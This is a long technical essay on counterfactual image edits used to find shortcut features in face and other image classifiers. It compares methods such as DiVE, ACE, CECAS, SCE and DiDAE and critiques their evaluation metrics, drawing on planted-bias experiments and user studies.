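Alignment can suggest a dependency that isn't there. Suppose a "smiling" classifier and a "lipstick" classifier both use the photograph's brightness as a shortcut, but neither uses the other's attribute. An edit that lowers the "smiling" score by darkening the picture will also lower the "lipstick" score, without changing the lips.

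The generator can also produce a false sign of dependence. Oueslati and colleagues found that when C-VCE edited the "male" attribute, it kept long hair but removed make-up, because make-up is more closely associated with that attribute in CelebA. The output of a "heavy makeup" classifier would then change even if the target classifier did not use make-up. Cohen and colleagues' autoencoder was trained without attribute labels, but part of its training data came from CelebA, so similar associations may affect its edits.

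A classifier also may not measure the attribute it is named after. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. They disagreed about "male" in 23 images and "smiling" in 141, but about "big nose" in 286, "arched eyebrows" in 406 and "pointy nose" in 490. If both had chosen each label by coin toss, they would have disagreed in about 500. The link between "pointy nose" and "smiling" is therefore hard to interpret. The "pointy nose" classifier may have learned to use smiles as a shortcut, or CelebA's annotators may have been more inclined to call a nose pointy on a smiling face.

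The two new annotators disagreed about "high cheekbones" in 512 images, slightly more often than expected by chance. Yet when Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, the original labels for high cheekbones matched in 93% of them. CelebA's annotators were apparently following a fairly consistent rule that the new annotators didn't share. If that rule was partly "is this person smiling?", then the strong alignment between "smiling" and "high cheekbones" reflects how the images were labeled more than the bone structure of the faces.

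A network may score even a well-defined attribute with mediocre accuracy. *DifCluE* (2025), which also uses a separate CelebA network to score edited faces, reports a precision of 0.93 for "smiling" but 0.80 for blond hair, so one in five of the faces that network classifies as blond is not labeled blond. Jeanneret and colleagues add that a network trained on CelebA may have learned the dataset's correlations, in which case its scores can change for attributes that the edit didn't alter.

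The method can also miss real dependencies. Like Goldwasser and Hooker's ranking, it covers only attributes that have a scorer, and its averages can hide an effect that occurs on only a few faces. Cohen and colleagues note that a spurious correlation may affect only a few images in which rare features occur together. If eight faces out of 400 have a relative change of 0.5 and the rest have none, the average is 0.01, which is easy to miss in a matrix of 1,600 numbers.

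The main remedy is to use the matrix as a guide and then look at individual faces. Checking the relative change for each face can identify the few that are hidden in an average, and looking at the picture may show whether the lips changed colour or the whole photograph got darker. For one "male" edit, the make-up and lipstick scores rose, the goatee score fell, and the face did appear to gain make-up and lose hair.

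Cohen and colleagues also recommend better autoencoders. Theirs did poorly on the Waterbirds pictures, probably because its training images covered so many kinds of subject. A scorer trained separately on different photographs would be another useful check because it is less likely to share the target classifier's shortcuts.

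## Do the edits find a shortcut that was planted on purpose?

Nobody knows how much the classifiers in the last two sections relied on lipstick, cheekbones or a frown, so nobody can say how often the edits were right. Researchers can instead test the edits on a shortcut they planted themselves. For example, they train a "smiling" classifier on photographs in which every smiling person is a man and every unsmiling person is a woman. They train a second classifier, the control, on photographs in which gender and smiling are unrelated. Edits should then change a face's apparent gender for the first classifier but not for the control. The control is needed because a generator that makes faces more masculine whenever it adds a smile would seem to find the shortcut in any classifier.

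Planting a correlation does not guarantee that the classifier will use it, as Goyal and colleagues found with coloured bars. In the planted smile data, the mouth and the person's gender predict the label equally well, and the network may use either or both. A careful test therefore also measures how much the classifier relies on the shortcut without using edits, for instance by comparing its accuracy on men and on women.

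### Smiling men and unsmiling women

Singla and colleagues ran this test on CelebA with their method, progressive exaggeration, which trains a generator for each classifier. They edited faces to push the "smiling" score above 0.9 or below 0.1. They then used a separate gender classifier, which they assumed to be perfect, to compare each edited face with the original.

For the biased classifier, 12% of the edits towards "smiling" and 35% of the edits towards "not smiling" changed the person's apparent gender. For the control, the figures were 7% and 8%. The shortcut is therefore obvious in the edits towards "not smiling" but barely visible in those towards "smiling". If each figure came from 200 edits, a gap of five points would arise by chance about one time in eleven, and a gap of 27 points practically never.

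Even the 35% may not all be due to the classifier. Singla and colleagues note that a GAN trained on biased data will reproduce the bias, and their generator was trained on images in which only men smiled. The control had its own generator, so comparing the two does not separate the generator's influence from the classifier's.

They also tested whether people would notice the gender change. Eight crowd workers looked at each series of edited faces, with 200 series per classifier, and voted on whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. The majority chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5% of the biased classifier's series and for none of the control's. The paper reports the workers' accuracy as 93.75%, but it counts "smile" as the right answer for both classifiers, so a series in which everyone missed the gender change counts as a success.

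Singla and colleagues explain that the gender changes were subtle and spread over large parts of the face. They were much easier to see next to the control's edits of the same photograph, but someone auditing a real classifier would not normally have an unbiased one for comparison. Still, an auditor doesn't need to spot the shortcut in every series. If one series in eight looks suspicious and false alarms are this rare, looking through a few dozen should be enough to make an auditor suspect a shortcut.

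### Edits that do more than add a smile

The most obvious way to make a smile classifier say "smiling" is to add a smile, which tells a researcher nothing new. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call such edits trivial. Their method, DiVE, came out in 2021 and searches for several edits of the same photograph at once, with a penalty for making them alike:

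L_div = √( Σ cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) ), summed over all i ≠ j

Here εᵢ is the change that edit i makes to the image's code, and the cosine measures how closely two changes point in the same direction. The penalty is 0 when all the changes are at right angles to each other. It is √2 for two edits that point the same way, because the sum counts each pair twice.

This is not always enough, because several entries in the code may affect the smile, so edits at right angles could produce slightly different smiles. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore estimate how strongly the classifier responds to each entry using Fisher information, which averages the squared gradient of the log-probability. One version of DiVE sorts the entries by influence and holds a different block fixed in each edit. The most successful version groups entries that jointly affect the prediction and lets each edit change only one group.

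For the invented classifier with the logit 2s + 1.5m − 2, smile and make-up have influences in the ratio 4 to 2.25, the squares of their weights. If the two features fall into separate groups, one edit changes only the smile and the other only the make-up. The make-up edit shows that make-up alone can flip the prediction.

A flip after a make-up edit doesn't show that make-up matters much to the classifier. If make-up's weight were only 0.1, the prediction for a face with a logit of −0.05 would still flip when make-up rose by 0.5. An edit that isn't allowed to change the smile must change something else, and for a face close to the boundary, changing almost any other attribute is enough to flip the prediction.

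Rodríguez and colleagues used a separate face network to count non-trivial edits. An edit counted if it flipped the target classifier's prediction but the separate network's prediction didn't match the new label. For "young", 5% of progressive exaggeration's edits counted, compared with 19% for xGEM+, their improved version of an earlier latent-space search. The basic DiVE reached 44% and the version with groups 51%. Much of the gain came from the autoencoder, which they trained so that each entry in the code would control a separate feature. Giving xGEM+ the same kind of autoencoder raised its share to 35%.

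The scorer may exaggerate these differences. An appendix to *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* reports a study in which 20 people judged whether the target attribute was present in edited faces. By their answers, 38.4% of xGEM+'s edits were non-trivial, compared with 41.9% for the best version of DiVE. This gap of 3.5 points is much smaller than the 32-point gap in the main test, though the two tests used different faces. The correlation between the people's answers and the scorer's was also weak, between 0.17 and 0.37 depending on the method.

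### DiVE on the planted gender shortcut

Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the smile test with an autoencoder that had not seen the biased selection of photographs. This removes the main objection to the earlier experiment. The table gives the share of edits that changed a person's apparent gender:

| Method | Biased, towards "smiling" | Control, towards "smiling" | Biased, towards "not smiling" | Control, towards "not smiling" |
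|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive exaggeration | 12% | 7% | 35% | 8% |
| xGEM+ | 29% | 13% | 33% | 15% |
| DiVE | 22% | 10% | 36% | 7% |

All three methods changed gender more often for the biased classifier. But xGEM+ also changed it in 13% of its edits towards "smiling" for the unbiased control classifier, which is more often than progressive exaggeration did for the biased one. A rate of 12% therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how often the same method changes gender for an unbiased classifier.

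The methods also differ greatly in a way that is not obvious from the table. An edit towards "smiling" should not change a man's gender, because the biased classifier already associates men with smiles. After DiVE's edits in this direction, 89% of the faces looked male. Only 22% had changed gender, so at least 67% must have looked male at the start and at most 33% female. DiVE therefore turned at least two thirds of the women into men, while the same calculation for progressive exaggeration gives at most a fifth. Towards "not smiling", both methods turned about two thirds or more of the men into women.

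Surprisingly many of DiVE's starting faces were men, even though most of the faces that a classifier with this bias labels "not smiling" should be women. The test counted only edits that flipped the prediction, so one possible reason is that the search succeeded more often on men. Failures could well have been common, since only 44.6% of DiVE's edits flipped the prediction when Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed them for an ordinary smile classifier. Allowing 100 search steps raised this to 92%.

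Rodríguez and colleagues measured how biased the classifier was, since it might not have relied fully on gender. They took the difference between its accuracy on men and on women, separately for smiling and unsmiling faces. The gaps were 0.75 and 0.67 for the biased classifier and 0.04 and 0.00 for the control, so the biased classifier had learned the planted shortcut. They then judged each method by how close its share of gender changes came to these gaps. I don't find this comparison convincing, because the two numbers measure different things. At most 33% of the starting faces were women, so DiVE could not have come near 0.75 in the first column even if it had turned every woman into a man. The difference from the control is a better measure.

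### Too easy a test?

Jeanneret and colleagues object to the whole set-up because two attributes are perfectly correlated in the planted data and the test assumes that no others are related. In CelebA's real labels, many attributes are correlated to different degrees. A method that detects the planted shortcut could still miss a weak one, or confuse several that occur together.

They also object to ranking methods by how few attributes their edits change, since a method that can edit only the smile would rank well. Their alternative is the Correlation Difference, which the last section introduced. If a scorer records each attribute as having appeared (+1), disappeared (−1) or stayed the same (0), then for a target attribute q and an editing method M,

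CD = Σ | c_qa − c^M_qa |, summed over the attributes a

where c_qa is the correlation between q and a in the dataset's labels, and c^M_qa is the correlation between their recorded changes. Lower values are supposed to be better. Four invented edits for a smile classifier show how it works:

| Edit | Smile | Lipstick | High cheekbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
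| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Changes in lipstick correlate with changes in the smile at 0.71, and changes in cheekbones correlate with them at 1. If the label correlations are 0.2 and 0.7, the Correlation Difference is 0.51 + 0.30 = 0.81. A method that changed only the smile would score 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.90, counting the missing correlations as zero. The two scores are nearly equal, even though the first method changes other attributes too often and the second never changes them.

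The metric uses the labels as its reference, so it can give a better score to edits that miss a planted shortcut. Suppose smiling and gender are almost unrelated in the ordinary labels, but a classifier has learned to associate smiles with men. A faithful edit changes both attributes together, so their correlation is close to 1 and adds nearly 1 to the total, while an edit that misses the shortcut adds almost nothing.

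The totals for DiME and DiVE are nearly equal and average out to a mismatch of about 0.06 per attribute. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the two methods reveal correlations about equally well, and that DiME's lower count of changed attributes had wrongly made it look better.

### How later papers use the metric

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report the Correlation Difference, but they disagree on what it measures. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) introduced ECED, a diffusion method that edits only the region a heatmap marks as important. On the higher-resolution CelebA-HQ faces, its smile edits changed 1.32 attributes on average, the fewest of any method compared. Yet its Correlation Difference was the worst, at 5.08, against 1.82 for DiME and 2.21 and 2.61 for the two versions of ACE. This could be the problem Jeanneret and colleagues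 warned about, where a method reveals little because it changes little. But ECED and ACE edited images for different target classifiers, which may rely on different attributes.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes the Correlation Difference as the average number of other attributes that an edit changes by accident, but that is the older count the metric was meant to improve on. Its method, CECAS, scored 2.42 for smiles, just ahead of DiME at 2.52 and ACE at 2.76. DiME scored 1.82 in the ECED comparison, and that 0.70 difference between the two papers is larger than CECAS's lead over either method, so I would not read anything into gaps of a few tenths.

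CECAS also has a different aim from DiVE. It estimates which features are spurious and penalises edits that change them, on the grounds that such changes are seldom useful explanations even if the classifier relies on those features. As an example of what CECAS avoids, the paper shows ACE edits from "young" to "old" that put dark patches on women's chins, and attributes them to the link between beards and age among men. Someone looking for shortcuts would want to see those patches, because they might mean that the age classifier responds to beards. A method that suppresses them could score well on a biased classifier without revealing the bias.

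In February 2026, Guo and colleagues still reported the metric for MaskDiME, calling it "Counterfactual Difference". They describe it as a check that the edits agree with correlations in the training data, and this description is closer to the original formula.

Planting the same shortcut at several strengths answers the complaint about all-or-nothing tests more directly. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does this with classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers linked the diagnosis to the view from which the X-ray was taken, at ten levels of bias, and trained classifiers at each level. They then edited the view and measured how often the prediction changed, using random changes that needed no generator as a control. The edits showed that classifiers relied on the view, which accuracy figures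 had not revealed. However, the researchers chose which attribute to edit, so the experiment tests whether edits can confirm a suspected shortcut, not whether they can reveal an unsuspected one. A similar series for smiles and gender would show how strong a shortcut must be before DiVE or DiME detects it.

### Can people read the edits?

A scorer that measures gender will detect a change in gender, but a person has to notice the change and then decide whether it matters. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether edits help people do this better than looking only at images and the classifier's predictions.

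Peeky and Stretchy are two animals made of eight blocks, invented so that nobody would bring prior knowledge to the task. Peeky's movable legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. When the legs are in between, either animal is equally likely, but in the training images these ambiguous Stretchies were more often red and the ambiguous Peekies more often blue. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks, though this gave no extra help with the ambiguous cases. Background and posture were unrelated to which animal was shown.

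Because a program generated the images, the researchers could change exactly one property at a time and measure the effect on the classifier's predictions. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, while changing the animal's colour flipped 7.1%, the shape of the blocks 3.9% and the background 2.6%. Colour was a real shortcut, because changing it consistently pushed the score towards one animal. The background was not a shortcut, since changing it pushed the score in random directions.

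The classifier was an invertible network, which converts an image into a list of features and can convert the features back into an image. Its logit is a weighted sum of the features, so adding a multiple of the weights to the features changes the logit by a known amount. Running the network backwards on the changed features then produces the edited image without a separate generator.

The main study had 240 participants, all with an academic degree, in three groups of 80. One group saw edits in which the score gradually changed. The second saw a plain grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns by how certain the classifier was. The third saw "concepts", which are highlighted regions where particular patterns inside the network were active. After video tutorials, everyone judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The researchers then excluded 48 people whose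 written answers suggested that they had misunderstood or copied their replies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Attribute | Right answer | Edits | Grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
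| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, the edits were not significantly better than the grid. They helped people find the colour shortcut, which only 59% found with the grid (guessing would give 50%). But 21% of people who saw the edits wrongly thought the background mattered, compared with 4% of those who saw the grid. Both differences were statistically significant, although the researchers had not planned to compare single attributes.

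The false alarms occurred because the edits also shifted the background's colour slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned seeing the background change, and 12 of them took this as a sign that the background was relevant. Some participants, across all the groups, made the opposite mistake and dismissed a relevant attribute because they expected it to fit every image. A single blue Stretchy convinced them that colour didn't matter.

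Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on these animals would probably also do badly on natural images with overlapping features. Faces have overlapping features, since lipstick and a smile occupy the same pixels, much as colour and block shape do here. The false alarms are also likely to occur with faces, and may get worse, because many face generators make changes to hair, skin and lighting that are far larger than a shift of 0.045 in one background colour. People also have expectations about faces, which they didn't have about Peeky. They can name lipstick at once, but may see nothing strange in a face that becomes more feminine as it gains make-up.

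The grid is worth trying on faces too, because it takes very little effort. Sorting ordinary photographs by the biased smile classifier's score would probably put men at one end and women at the other, and most people would notice. The grid is less informative for an ordinary classifier, because it shows which attributes correlate with a high score but not which ones the classifier uses.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

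In all these tests, somebody supplied the right attribute to check, whereas the auditor of a real classifier would have to come up with it unaided. Singla's and Rodríguez's teams had a gender scorer ready because they had planted a gender shortcut. "Smile and gender" was one of only two answers offered to the crowd workers, and they still mostly didn't choose it. Sixt's participants went through a list of five attributes that included the planted colour. Cohen and colleagues also knew which attribute to check in their arched-eyebrows test.

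In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artefacts in training images and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations they tested were ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmap-like methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact when the classifier did not rely on it. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts.

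Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactual edits, which might do better. If a classifier relied on blur, an edit could sharpen the background. But CelebA's 40 labels don't include a sharp background, so no scorer trained on them would report the change, and a person comparing the two faces would probably be looking at the mouth. Shortcuts confined to a small area, such as the copyright mark that *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) planted in CelebA photographs, should be easier to spot if the generator can draw them.

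## When does an edit mislead about what the classifier uses?

An edit can flip a prediction and still mislead about why it flipped. Suppose a generator has a single control, z, and draws every face with smile s = z and make-up m = 0.3 + 0.5z, perhaps because the smiling people in its training photographs wore more make-up. The target classifier computes the logit 4s − 2, so it ignores make-up.

A face with z = 0.3 has a smile of 0.3, make-up of 0.45 and a logit of −0.8. Moving z to 0.5 raises the logit to 0 and flips the prediction, but it also raises make-up to 0.55. Setting make-up alone to 0.55, with the smile still at 0.3, would leave the logit at −0.8. Someone comparing only the two pictures could easily suspect a make-up shortcut, because the edit is entangled, meaning that the generator changes both attributes together whether or not the classifier uses both.

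Edits from this generator can't be used to distinguish the classifier from one that does use make-up. For example, a second classifier could have the logit 3s + 2m − 2.6. On every face the generator can draw, m equals 0.3 + 0.5s, so this logit also equals 4s − 2, and the two classifiers give identical scores and edits. They differ only on faces outside the generator's range, such as one with a smile of 0.3 and make-up of 0.55, where the second classifier's logit is −0.6. Using one generator for both classifiers normally helps rule out the generator's biases, but here it would wrongly suggest that they rely on the same attributes.

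Real generators have many more controls, so their attributes are less tightly tied, but the number of dimensions still involves a trade-off. Goldwasser and Hooker liken their search to an adversarial attack along a low-dimensional manifold. Having few dimensions makes invisible speckle hard to produce, but leaves fewer ways to change one attribute without changing another.

### Dark patches on women's chins

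The dark patches that ACE put on some women's chins are harder to interpret, because either the generator or the classifier could have caused them. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues regard them as artefacts that make the explanation meaningless.

But ACE follows the age classifier's gradient, and the celebrity photographs used to train the diffusion model include very few bearded women, so the change seems unlikely to come from the generator. The classifier may have learned that a dark chin indicates age. Qiao and colleagues did not test this. They could, for instance, have darkened the chin in an unedited photograph and checked the classifier's score.

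Their remedy, CECAS, tries to keep such features fixed during the search:

1. An autoencoder splits the target classifier's internal features into a part that strongly influences the label and a "spurious" part.
2. A small extra network learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone.
3. The search for an edit works much as in ACE, but with a penalty whenever the extra network's output changes.
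4. A mask restores the original photograph wherever the edit did not need to change it.

The split relies on the causal and spurious parts being independent. If they were fully independent, the extra network would be useless, because a part that is independent of everything that determines the label can't predict it. In practice the network presumably learns whatever dependence remains, and it is hard to know which facial features that involves.

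CECAS flipped 96% of age predictions on CelebA-HQ, compared with 63% for ACE in the same tests, so the penalty need not prevent flips. But on CelebA smiles, the success rate fell steadily as the penalty grew stronger. Qiao and colleagues conclude that spurious shortcuts had produced many of the flips under a weak penalty. If so, the method hides the shortcuts an auditor is looking for. The drop in success may itself be a sign of a shortcut, although almost any extra restriction makes flipping harder. Penalising changes to an equally large, random part of the features would show how much of the drop to expect anyway.

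### Should related attributes change together?

Researchers disagree about whether an edit should keep related attributes fixed. Suppose a classifier for "attractive" lowers its score for grey hair and ignores wrinkles. One researcher edits a photo of a 40-year-old to look 70 and lets the hair turn grey, as it would with age, and the score falls. Another adds only the wrinkles, and the score stays the same. Both results are correct. The first edit tests whether the classifier would score this person differently at 70, and the second tests whether it responds to wrinkles.

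In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) argue that changing one attribute should also change whatever it affects, and they object to methods that ignore these effects. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To intervene on an attribute, they set its value, ignore the arrows leading into it and recompute everything downstream. For example, turning off a lawn sprinkler makes the grass drier but does not change the season. They also object to searches that start from a flipped prediction and only then look at what changed, since some changes may be there only because they make the real cause more likely. The make-up in the one-knob example is one such change.

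They tested the approach on synthetic scenes of coloured objects, since no face generator met their requirements. The dataset contains every combination of six factors, so they could look up each edited image instead of generating it. They let the label influence the floor colour, then discarded images that were too bright or too dark, which made the wall colour correlate with the label too. For one misclassified image, they drew 100 altered versions for each possible value of each factor. Only changing the floor colour corrected the prediction, so the wall's correlation with the label did not distort the method's result.

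For faces, someone has to supply the causal graph. *Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing* (Tan, Rajanala and colleagues, 2026) infers one from CelebA's labels with an algorithm that tests which attributes remain dependent when others are held constant. The method then restricts edits to regions linked with the inferred causes. Its edits changed fewer attributes than ACE's: 1.63 versus 2.94 for smile edits, and 1.92 versus 3.20 for age edits.

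The graph has an arrow from "grey hair" to "young", although ageing turns hair grey. The arrow makes more sense as a description of the labels, because annotators judged age from photographs and grey hair would have influenced them. But then the graph describes how people labelled the pictures, and an edit that follows it won't necessarily show how faces age. The graph also lists grey hair among the influences on smiling, which is hard to defend on either reading. The paper also says in one place that age edits target the double-chin region and in another that they exclude it.

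Tan and colleagues distinguish generating causally coherent faces from revealing a model's decision boundary, and say their main aim is the former. A causal edit shows how the prediction would change if, say, a person's age were different and its usual effects followed. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know which visible features affect the output, so everything the classifier ignores should stay fixed. If a causal edit changes grey hair and wrinkles together, the auditor can't attribute the change in score to either one.

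He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, go further and leave out the classifier. Given images of healthy people and of patients, their method separates what the two sets share from what distinguishes them, then swaps only the distinguishing factors. They present its lower sensitivity to classifiers' shortcuts as an advantage, which it is for studying a disease. But the method would produce the same edit for a classifier that uses a shortcut and one that doesn't, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether a classifier relies on the shortcut.

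### Edits that miss a shortcut

An edit can't reveal that a classifier uses a feature if the generator can't draw that feature. C-VCE, for example, failed to put beards on women. Oueslati and colleagues explain that their model suppresses combinations rare in CelebA and keeps the original features. Parafita and Vitrià had described the underlying problem years earlier. A GAN's discriminator penalises images that look unlike the training photographs, so the generator gets little useful training in drawing a woman with a moustache. It may fail to add the moustache, or make the face less feminine until a moustache fits. In the second case, the prediction may change in response to the moustache while the picture shows a change of gender, so the edit misses one dependency and falsely suggests another.

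Poor reconstruction can also remove a shortcut before the search begins. If a classifier relies on a small earring and the autoencoder smooths it away, no edit can remove it. Diffusion methods have a similar problem because they must first find noise from which the model will redraw the photograph, and a common way of finding it loses fine detail. A newer method stores the noise needed at every step and recovers the original exactly, but the model may still be unable to edit some of the details it recovers.

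Even a faithful edit can show only one of several changes that would each flip the classifier's decision. A search that stops at the first flip may change the smile and never try the make-up, although changing either would have been enough. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend producing a set of edits for each image that together reveal all the relevant features, with each edit ideally changing a single concept. DiVE's search for non-trivial edits had the same purpose.

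The smallest edit is not always the easiest to interpret. When a face is close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", a combination of faint, unrelated changes may flip the prediction. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, argues that one decisive change to the mouth would be more useful, even if it is a larger edit.

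### Adversarial changes in realistic images

A realistic edit can still be adversarial. Suppose a classifier's "smiling" score has no overall relation to brightness but rises and falls by 0.02 as a photograph gets brighter. For a face that scores 0.49, the smallest edit that flips the prediction may be a slight change in brightness. The edited photograph looks ordinary, but brightness doesn't consistently affect the score, and the same change might lower it for another face.

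Such cases seem to be less common than adversarial examples made directly from pixels. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) compared the two on images from a known generating process, so it could check whether an attack had changed the true label. Pixel attacks worked on almost any image. Attacks through the latent space had only limited success, and moving far enough in that space sometimes made an image easier to classify. But an editing method searches for whatever change flips the prediction rather than picking images at random, so it can find a weakness even if few images have one.

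Zaher and colleagues respond by having the search measure distance using the internal features of networks that resist adversarial changes, so a step counts as large when it changes those features. The search then follows a path through StyleGAN's latent space that is short by this measure. This is meant to keep the search from treating an adversarial change as a small step in a meaningful direction.

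### A smoothed copy of the classifier

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues change the gradient instead. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), trains a second network to imitate the target classifier on altered images, including blends of two photographs and images with adversarial changes. The second network's output changes more smoothly than the target's as the image changes. SCE follows the second network's gradient through a diffusion model, but checks the target classifier after each step and stops when the target's prediction flips.

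SCE has two further mechanisms that make its edits easier to interpret. After every step, it restores areas that did not need to change, whereas ACE does so only at the end. When SCE edits the same photograph again, it also blocks the changes it has already used. If the first edit removed a hat, the next one has to leave the hat in place and change something else.

To detect adversarial edits, the researchers trained yet another imitation of the classifier from a different random start and checked whether each edit flipped its prediction too. The table multiplies the reported share of successful flips by the share of those that the imitation reproduced. It therefore gives the percentage of all attempted images with a flip that carried over:

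| Classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 97% | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| Blond hair | 41% | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| Smiling, with planted copyright tag | 19% | 11% | 9% | 94% |
| The same task, with a vision transformer | 32% | 14% | 8% | 42% |

SCE did worst on ordinary smiles, where it failed to flip nearly a fifth of the predictions. It did far better when the researchers added a small copyright-like tag that correlated with smiling. On the ordinary network with this tag, DiME flipped 88.5% of predictions, but only about one in eight of those flips carried over to the imitation. The success rate alone would make DiME look nearly as good as SCE.

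The researchers also removed each mechanism in turn, using images of a bright or dark square with background brightness as a planted shortcut. Without the diffusion model, 41% of the flips carried over, compared with 96% for the full method. Without the smoothed copy, the share of successful edits dropped from 100% to 2%, so smoothing mattered on this task mainly because it allowed the search to find an edit at all. Without the lock, a measure of how much two edits of the same image differed fell from 95.5 to 7.4, so repeating the search with different random noise would mostly have produced the same explanation twice.

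On faces, SCE found two edits that changed the classifier's prediction for one person to "not smiling". One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other drew a black outline around the face without touching the mouth. For blond hair, one edit darkened the hair and another changed features associated with gender. An auditor who saw only the darker hair would have had no reason to suspect a gender shortcut, so a single edit is not enough. The black outline is harder to interpret because it may show that the classifier uses the edge of the face, but it also resembles a pattern that makes several similar networks misclassify images.

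### Changing one direction at a time

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers later reported that SCE reliably flips face predictions, but often through masks and textures that don't look like real faces. Checking a second imitation doesn't catch this if the pattern fools both networks.

Their alternative is the disentangled diffusion autoencoder, or DiDAE, which Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, first described in January. It changes a face in four steps:

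1. CLIP, a large network trained on images and their captions, converts the photograph into a list of numbers.
2. A "dictionary" of directions divides this list into components. For CelebA, the researchers fit the directions to the attribute labels, so that one component follows blond hair and another follows gender.
3. A simple linear approximation of the target classifier determines whether to raise or lower a chosen component. The later version moves it to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real photographs.
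4. A diffusion model draws the face from the altered list, while stored noise preserves the pose, layout and texture.

No step in DiDAE needs the classifier's gradient, and changing another component takes only one more drawing. On blond hair, DiDAE made about 14 edits per second, while SCE made about one every 50 seconds. DiDAE can also separate features that occupy the same part of a picture. SCE's lock works largely by area, so SCE struggles to make more than two edits of one photograph and cannot easily separate hair colour from a general change in apparent gender.

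The blond-hair classifier had a planted gender shortcut that held in 98% of its training images. The later study scored the two methods as follows, with higher numbers better throughout:

| Measure | SCE | DiDAE |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a flip that carried over to a second network | 96.5% | 58.9% |
| Difference between two edits of one photograph | 22.8 | 71.8 |
| Concentration of an edit on one attribute | 29.5 | 61.1 |
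| Share of the classifier's errors removed by retraining with the edits | 23.4% | 35.5% |

DiDAE's success rate is lower partly because its edits are cleaner. The classifier used both hair colour and gender, so when an edit changed only one, the other still favoured the original label. Bender, Kunz and colleagues say that whether the prediction flips is then close to a coin toss. Counting only flips discards evidence, because an edit that doesn't flip the prediction may still change the score and so show that the classifier used the attribute.

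The comparison has weaknesses. The networks that measured the last two properties were trained on the same labels as DiDAE's directions, and the researchers acknowledge that this gives DiDAE an advantage. The SCE figures come from a single run, while DiDAE's are averages of four runs. In the January study, SCE scored slightly higher on the retraining measure (23.4% versus 20.4%).

DiDAE doesn't eliminate entanglement either. A direction fitted to CelebA's "male" label can include anything that tends to go with that label, such as short hair or a lack of make-up. An unsupervised dictionary doesn't use labels, but its directions may not match anything a person would name. In an experiment with railway pictures, an edit along a direction named "tracks" often redrew the whole scene and sometimes left no train. The researchers check after each edit that the intended component has changed, but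 this doesn't show that everything else has stayed the same.

The linear approximation also needs checking. For a boat classifier with a planted water-jet shortcut, it predicted 444 flips from the water-jet direction and 309 from a direction named "hertfordshire". The researchers then generated the images, ran the real classifier on them and checked that the intended component had moved. This confirmed 92 of the water-jet flips but only 4 of the "hertfordshire" flips. Without these checks, "hertfordshire" would have ranked second despite having almost no confirmed effect.

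### Scores that reward the wrong edits

Papers on editing methods usually report three things, namely how realistic the edited images are, how close they stay to the originals and how often the prediction flips. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, showed that such scores can put nearly invisible, adversarial-like edits ahead of clear ones. They compared a plain search over pixels, a pixel search guided by an autoencoder, and a network that both classifies and generates images. These are some of their results for MNIST:

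| Method | Distance from the original | FID | Second classifier agrees with the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 16.1 | 24.9 | 48% |
| Search guided by an autoencoder | 42.8 | 173.8 | 39% |
| Generative network | 99.2 | 37.9 | 92% |

The plain pixel search has lower distances and FIDs, which are supposed to be better, but people found it hard to see the intended digit in its edits, and a separately trained classifier agreed with the new label less than half the time. In one example, an edited 7 that still looked like a 7 had a distance about ten times smaller than an edit that turned it into a recognisable 9.

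The distance score is misleading because a real change of digit has to add or remove whole strokes. FID can also fail, because tiny changes may hardly affect the statistics it compares. FID did better on CelebA-HQ faces edited to add or remove make-up, where the generative network had the best score (98, compared with 206 for the pixel search). A score that works on one dataset may fail on another.

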